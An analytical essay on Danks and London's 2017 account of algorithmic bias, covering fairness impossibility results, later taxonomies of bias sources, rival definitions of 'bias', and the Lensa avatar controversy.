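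Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the outcome. People who have the outcome should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not have it. A method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The proof holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to human judges. Later researchers found more such conflicts, and *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that no two of calibration, equal error rates and equal rates of positive predictions can hold together when base rates differ.

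These results, which Danks and London do not cite, strengthen the case that no system can be unbiased by every standard. They also show a kind of conflict that the 2017 paper does not describe. The lender's choice was between accuracy and the law, but here the conflict is among several statistical standards, each supported by a moral argument.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, objected that practitioners rarely need exact equality. If they tolerate differences of five percentage points, and the base rates are less than 20 points apart, many combinations of error rates and precision nearly satisfy all the criteria. The researchers also found such solutions in real data from a Ukrainian mathematics exam, for almost any number of students selected. The base rates there were 40% for rural and 28% for urban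 students. For the German exam, with rates of 27% and 9%, they found none. But the data they searched already included the outcomes, so a developer who has to select people in advance may be unable to find a fair selection even where one exists.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out how large the conflict is. For yes-or-no outcomes, and scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, they proved that

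total unfairness = mean squared error × (a group's share of people with the outcome − its share of people without it)

Total unfairness is a weighted sum of the miscalibration between groups and the differences in average score among people with the same outcome. Unfairness in one direction can cancel unfairness in the other. In the table above, group A makes up 71% of the reoffenders and 38% of the others, so the total would be about a third of the mean squared error. A more accurate model has less total unfairness to divide between the two kinds. Elzayn and Goldin tried existing fairness methods on the COMPAS data and found that those that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, as well as the total. For outcomes that are not simply yes or no, such as income, total unfairness is less closely tied to error, and all the criteria can sometimes be met at once.

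Base rates can also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and equal precision can become compatible if people respond to the consequences of being classified and the authorities adjust those consequences.

Some philosophers doubt that the theorems show a conflict in fairness. Brian Hedden, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that calibration within groups is the only statistical criterion that fairness requires. If so, unequal false positive rates don't by themselves make a calibrated score unfair. The theorems show that the criteria conflict, but not which of them fairness requires.

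### What to do about a harmful bias

Danks and London want developers to ask first whether a bias is a problem, all things considered. To answer that, developers need to know how people will use the system and which norms apply to that use. If the bias is a problem, they can redesign the system or narrow its use. For example, the makers of the car that learned to drive in Pittsburgh could gather data from other cities or sell the car only in Pittsburgh. Developers can also compensate for the bias, either in the algorithm or in how people use its output. If none of this is enough, someone has to make a value judgment about which available algorithm is least bad.

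The UNIDIR primer adds that buyers can help by specifying which biases they won't accept or by demanding details of the training data. It also says that a bias may make a weapon too risky to permit. Danks and London do not discuss the option of prohibition, and choosing the least bad algorithm is a poor rule if using any of them is worse than using none.

Danks and London's most ambitious example is a self-driving car that protects its passengers at the expense of people outside. Whether people call this a moral bias depends on whether they think the car should count all lives equally or may give passengers extra weight. Danks and London then suppose that people would trust such cars only if the cars favoured passengers. Since they expect the cars to reduce road deaths, there might then be an obligation to accept the bias.

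The argument depends partly on whether people would ride in impartial cars. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, impartial cars would kill 500, and cars that favour passengers would kill 520. If nobody will ride in an impartial car, accepting the bias saves 480 lives a year. If people would come to trust impartial cars after a few years, accepting it may cause 20 extra deaths a year for as long as the design lasts. Danks and London offer no evidence either way and say the question needs empirical investigation. They also don't ask whether pedestrians would be safer than they are now. If so, pedestrians would benefit too, though less than passengers. If not, the cars would save passengers partly by killing people who never agreed to the trade-off.

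### Three senses of "statistical bias"

The passenger example involves a moral bias that serves another moral aim, not a statistical bias. In the other arguments, Danks and London use "statistical bias" for different things: a departure from the actual rates in a population, an estimator's average error, and a departure from what the algorithm would have done without some constraint.

| Argument or example | What the system departs from |
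|---|---|
| Smoothing reduces total error | The true value, on average over many samples |
| Weights correct a skewed sample | What the algorithm would do without the weights |
| Healthcare data show a desired distribution | The actual rates in the population |
| A lender ignores race | The actual rates in each group |
| A weapon holds its fire near a historical site | What the weapon would do without its ethical module |

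Evidence for one argument therefore doesn't support the others. The formula for mean squared error shows that smoothing can make estimates more accurate, but it doesn't justify training a healthcare model on a distribution that does not exist. Doing so requires a moral argument, and someone could reasonably accept the smoothing but reject the altered data. With the weights, the final estimate is correct, so the only "bias" is the developers' intervention.

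Of these meanings of bias, departure from what an unconstrained algorithm would do is the weakest, because there is no neutral algorithm to compare with. The UNIDIR primer itself notes that essentially all learning algorithms make assumptions. Yet it suggests that the only way to eliminate every bias might be to use a random number generator, which has no preferences or constraints. Such a generator would give the same range of forecasts to patients who nearly always recover as to patients who nearly always die, so it would be badly biased relative to the actual recovery rates.

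## How later writers used and disputed the paper

Later writers have mostly accepted the paper's list of sources of bias, adding to it or rearranging it. They have disagreed more about the paper's neutral definition of bias, and some use the list without the definition.

### New versions of the list

The 2018 UNIDIR primer, which grew out of a meeting in New York the previous October, keeps the paper's definition of bias and all five of its sources and applies them to weapons. It separates three technical sources (training data, focus and processing) from two that arise when people misuse a system or misunderstand its output. For example, a weapon that works well on open ground could be badly biased if a commander used it in a crowded city.

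The primer's main addition is about oversight. A growing number of governments accept that people should keep some control over such weapons, which means either predicting what a weapon will do or stepping in when it goes wrong. According to the primer, bias can enter at so many points that accurate prediction probably won't always be possible. Arms control has also traditionally focused on a weapon and its intended uses, but an inspector who tests a finished weapon in one setting may learn little about where its training data came from or how it would behave elsewhere.

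After reviewing research and press reports on racial and ethnic bias, Silva and Kenney (2018) extended the list to nine types in *Algorithms, Platforms, and Ethnic Bias*. They kept Danks and London's five and added automation bias, non-transparency bias, consumer bias and feedback loop bias. They arranged the nine in five phases: input, algorithmic operations, output, users and feedback. Most of the additions concern what happens once a system is in use. For instance, software trained on police records sends officers back to neighbourhoods they already watch closely, and what they record there can become training data for the next version. Silva and Kenney observe that such software in effect predicts future policing instead of future crime.

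They also give an example of processing bias that does not come from the data. Grading software averaged pupils' marks over a course, while teachers who saw the same marks took progress into account. For example, a pupil who scored 40, 60 and then 80 (invented figures) would get 60 from the software, but a teacher might reasonably give something nearer 80.

Silva and Kenney were looking for racially unfair outcomes and could use the list without adopting the neutral sense of "bias". They had more trouble using it to diagnose a real system. They concede that ProPublica's findings about the COMPAS score could indicate focus bias, training data bias or both. ProPublica could see the scores but not how the developer had produced them.

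In *Bias and Discrimination in AI*, Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020) grouped Danks and London's five sources of bias under three headings: modelling, training and usage. They also changed the meaning of focus bias. For Danks and London, it concerns which information a system uses, whereas Ferrer and colleagues describe it as using objective categories to make subjective judgements.

They keep the neutral definition of bias but use "discrimination" for the wrong that bias can lead to. In their example, hiring software that favours young people is biased, but it discriminates only if there is no good job-related reason to prefer them. Under the American four-fifths rule, a selection rate for a protected group below four-fifths of the rate for others can count as initial evidence of discrimination, but it is not enough to establish it. If an employer hired 50% of its younger applicants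 and 35% of its older ones, the ratio would be 70%, which is below the threshold.

### The choice of problem

Fazelpour and Danks made the most important change to the taxonomy in 2021. They kept the neutral definition of bias but organised its sources by stage of development: problem specification, data, modelling and validation, and deployment. The first stage, which covers the choice of what the algorithm should predict and for what purpose, has no counterpart in the 2017 list.

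The university in their example wants to admit students who will succeed, so it has to decide what counts as success. Students from groups A and B might average the same grades in their second year, but group B might do worse in the first year because its members have more difficulty settling in. A model would then favour group A if it predicted first-year grades, but not if it predicted second-year grades.

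None of the five sources in the 2017 list describes the first model's problem. The records are accurate and representative. The model might use only permitted, relevant information and process it faithfully. The university is using the model where it was intended to be used, and the staff know exactly what it predicts. One could stretch training data bias to cover the case, since first-year grades are a poor standard of success, but the university has to choose a different target because collecting more of the same records would not help.

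How the university uses the predictions also matters. If it used the same first-year predictions to decide who should get extra tutoring, group B would benefit. Fazelpour and Danks also describe a bias that comes from leaving a goal out of the target. If a model predicts which individuals will get low grades, the university will tend to help individuals and may neglect aims that concern whole groups, such as diversity.

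They also widen the last stage to include how people respond to an algorithm after its release, since those responses alter the data. For example, if support goes only to students below a certain average, some may let their grades slip to qualify. The 2017 list covers moving a system to a new context, but not the changes a system causes in its existing one.

The table shows where each of the five original sources of bias fits in Fazelpour and Danks's account. They do not sort the five by name, so the last column gives the closest fit.

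| Source in the 2017 paper | UNIDIR | Ferrer and colleagues | Fazelpour and Danks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Technical | Training | Data |
| Algorithmic focus | Technical | Modelling | Modelling and validation |
| Algorithmic processing | Technical | Modelling | Modelling and validation |
| Transfer context | Human | Usage | Deployment |
| Interpretation | Human | Usage | Deployment |
| (not in the list) | – | – | Problem specification |

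Some similar lists do not come from the paper, as far as their references show. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, name seven sources, from historical bias to deployment bias, but do not cite Danks and London. They reach the same practical lesson, that the remedy depends on the source of the bias. In their example, a model misses heart attacks in women because it was trained on too few such cases, and adding records solves the problem. A hiring model also rates women poorly, but adding records does not help because the model learned from ratings by people who undervalued women.

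The American standards agency NIST cites the 2017 paper in the reference list of its report on AI bias, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022). The report also describes bias as "not always a negative phenomenon", but that sentence has no citation and the idea is common in statistics, so it is not evidence that NIST got the idea from Danks and London.

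### Rival meanings of "bias"

Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, a review in *Frontiers in Big Data*, cite Danks and London among those who recognise that a biased system is sometimes preferable to a less biased one. But they think Danks and London's definition of bias as "deviation from a standard" is too broad. Any crime deviates from the standard of lawful behaviour, and an athlete who fails a try-out deviates from the standard for joining the team, yet nobody would call either a bias.

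The word "systematic", which Fazelpour and Danks added to the definition in 2021, excludes the single crime but not the career burglar. Waters and Honenberger instead define bias as the violation of a symmetry standard that matters in the context. Their definition excludes the burglar but is very broad in other ways. They count a data set as biased if it shows more prostate cancer in men than in women, though they class the bias as acceptable. On the 2017 definition, such a data set is unbiased relative to the true rates, which is closer to how most people would describe it.

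They took the idea of symmetry from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, whose own account is one of several that compete with the neutral definition.

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum reserved the morally significant sense of "bias" for systems that systematically and unfairly discriminate against some people in favour of others. A random fault that turns down one loan applicant is not systematic, and a lender that turns down people who seldom repay is not obviously unfair. On this view, a system can be free from bias and still have errors or some statistical slant, so it is reasonable to demand freedom from bias. This sense is also close to what most people mean when they complain of biased software. However, nobody can establish that a system is biased in this sense without first settling what is fair.

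In a 2022 book, Kelly defined bias as a systematic departure from a *genuine* norm or standard of correctness, whereas Danks and London allow any standard. Under their definition, the small share of women among aerospace engineers is a bias relative to the population, but under Kelly's it is a bias only if some norm for the size of that share really applies. Because people ought to follow genuine norms, a bias in Kelly's sense is always bad in some respect.

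Johnson (2024) writes in *Varieties of Bias* that Kelly's account also explains the "bias blind spot", the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself. On this account, people judge themselves and others by their own norms, so they usually find that they follow those norms and their opponents do not.

But not every systematic error is a bias. Johnson's example is someone who always mispronounces the name Gödel. Kelly also has to explain harmless uses such as "a biased coin", and does so by appeal to symmetry, since a biased coin is more likely to land on one side than the other.

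Gabbrielle Johnson and Louise Antony start from the problem that limited evidence always fits more than one conclusion, so something besides the evidence has to select one. They call whatever does this a bias. In human vision, for example, the pattern of light from a shaded circle on a page could come from a bump, a hollow or a flat drawing. The visual system settles on one reading by assuming that light comes from above. This assumption is usually right because the sun is overhead, but a deep-sea animal that lived with light from below would do better with the opposite one.

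Machine learning has the same need. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learning algorithm must favour some generalisations over others that fit its examples equally well, or it could not predict anything new. Computer scientists call this preference inductive bias. Waters and Honenberger point out that Mitchell's argument proves only that some bias is necessary. One of the generalisations that fit the examples gets every new case wrong, so a particular bias may be worse than making no prediction at all.

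Johnson also uses what she calls the functional view to show what prejudice in people and in machines has in common. In her example, three evaluators reject a woman who applies to study mathematics. One believes that women are bad at abstract thinking. Another professes equality but somehow finds her unsuitable, and the third is a program trained on the careers of past students. All three conclude from her sex that she is unsuitable, but they reach that conclusion in different ways. This helps to explain why prejudice is so hard to remove, since correcting one way of reaching the conclusion can leave the others in place.

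Fazelpour and Danks cite Antony and Johnson alongside the 2017 paper for the neutral definition of bias, but Antony and Johnson's view differs from Danks and London's. Johnson counts the assumption that light comes from above as a bias even when it leads to the right answer and deviates from no standard. Danks and London count bathroom scales that always read two kilograms too heavy as biased, though the readings involve no choice between conclusions.

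| | What makes something biased | Bad by definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Danks and London | It deviates from some standard | No |
| Waters and Honenberger | It breaks a symmetry that matters in the context | No |
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | It systematically and unfairly discriminates | Yes |
| Kelly | It systematically departs from a genuine norm | Yes, apart from uses like "a biased coin" |
| Johnson and Antony | It selects among conclusions that the evidence leaves open | No |

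### Edenberg and Wood's objection

Edenberg and Wood (2023), in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, object more to the effects of the neutral definition than to its accuracy. They agree with Danks and London that people use "bias" for too many things and that it helps to specify where a problem arises and whom it affects. They also accept that most scholars who separate the meanings want algorithms to meet moral standards, but they think making the word neutral works against that aim.

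Edenberg and Wood argue that when the public demands an end to algorithmic bias, it is usually demanding an end to racism, sexism and other long-standing prejudices. If "bias" means any deviation from a standard, no system will ever be free of it, and people who resist change can dismiss the demand as a technical mistake, like asking for "round squares". But the injustice is just as real even if the people complaining about it don't understand statistics.

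The worry is plausible, because the UNIDIR primer states that nobody can entirely eliminate algorithmic bias, and a company could quote that line against its critics. The quotation would be out of context, since the primer goes on to discuss which biases developers, buyers and regulators should reduce.

Edenberg and Wood also object that a company can use a list of sources to trace a bias to society and present its own technology as neutrally reflecting society. Their example is Lensa, a photo app to which Prisma Labs added a feature in 2022 that turned selfies into "magic avatars". The feature used Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on more than five billion captioned images from the web. One reporter, an Asian woman, got avatars that were topless or scantily dressed, while her male colleagues were shown as astronauts and warriors. Other women had similar experiences, and some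 users found that the app lightened their skin or made them thinner.

Prisma made it harder to produce adult images and added an explanation to its website. The company said that Stable Diffusion had learned from unfiltered internet content and so "reflects the biases humans incorporate into the images they produce". It also said that occasional sexualisation affected all genders, though in different ways. Edenberg and Wood reply that training on unfiltered content was a deliberate choice, and that anyone could have foreseen its effect on images of women. Others had trained the model, but Prisma chose to build a product on it and could have tested the results on women before release.

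The third danger they describe is that many discussions of algorithmic bias treat the status quo, with its own biases, as the only alternative to an imperfect algorithm. An algorithm may look good by comparison, but developers could also aim for something fairer than either.

The Lensa case supports the complaint about blame much better than the complaint about the neutral definition. Prisma admitted to "societal biases", in the ordinary bad sense, and attributed them to other people. It did not say that bias was harmless or that every system deviates from something. It could have shifted blame the same way using Friedman and Nissenbaum's vocabulary, since one of their three types of bias is "preexisting" bias, which enters a system from society.

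### What naming the standard can and cannot do

Danks and London's best answer is that anyone who alleges bias should name the standard. One could complain, for example, that Lensa sexualises women's portraits far more often than men's, and that a service should treat its customers with equal respect. Prisma cannot dismiss this by replying that all algorithms are biased, because the complaint does not ask for a system that is unbiased by every standard. Danks and London also expect companies that advertise neutrality to name their standard. The UNIDIR primer discusses bias in weapons partly to counter the belief that "technology is neutral".

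This deals with the "round squares" argument but leaves other problems, including who has to identify the source of a bias. The reporter could describe her avatars, but she could not find out how much of the fault lay in the web images, in Stable Diffusion or in Prisma's retraining. Silva and Kenney note that nearly all training data are proprietary, so outsiders can seldom check them without a lawsuit. If critics must identify the source before anyone takes them seriously, the companies that disclose the least will be the safest from criticism.

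Naming the source of a bias also does not establish who is responsible for it. "Training data bias" is a fair description of much of what happened with Lensa, and Prisma's explanation was largely true, but it omitted that people had chosen those data and that Prisma had chosen to use the result. The 2017 list does not require anyone to identify those choices. Fazelpour and Danks add problem specification, which covers one kind of choice, but a critic still has to ask who made it and what they could have foreseen.

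Edenberg and Wood would put more of the burden on companies. They suggest, as one model, the American system for approving drugs, under which the maker must show that a product is safe and effective before selling it. They do not think replacing "bias" with "justice" is enough, because people would then argue about how to define and measure justice, and companies could use that disagreement as an excuse too. They propose starting with cases nearly everyone agrees on, such as the wrongness of racial discrimination. A regulator would still have to tell companies what standard their products must meet, so this proposal needs the precision Danks and London ask for. It differs in requiring the developer, who has the information, to supply most of the proof.

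The first of two remaining disagreements is whether bias is bad by definition. This is partly a matter of words, since nobody in the dispute thinks that a smoothed medical estimate is morally wrong or that racial prejudice is harmless. But the definition affects the order of an argument, because a critic using the neutral one can measure a bias and then argue that it is wrong, while a critic using Friedman and Nissenbaum's has to show that something is unfair before calling it a bias.

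The second is whether neutral language helps or hinders people who want to hold developers accountable. A company could try to avoid blame under either definition, by admitting to bias in the neutral sense and saying that every system has some, or by denying bias in the unfair sense and saying that the difference in treatment was justified. Edenberg and Wood expect the first evasion to do more damage, while Danks and London expect vague accusations to obscure what needs fixing. Neither side tests its prediction. Researchers could describe the same faulty system to different people, using one definition or the other, and ask whom they blame and what they think the company should do.
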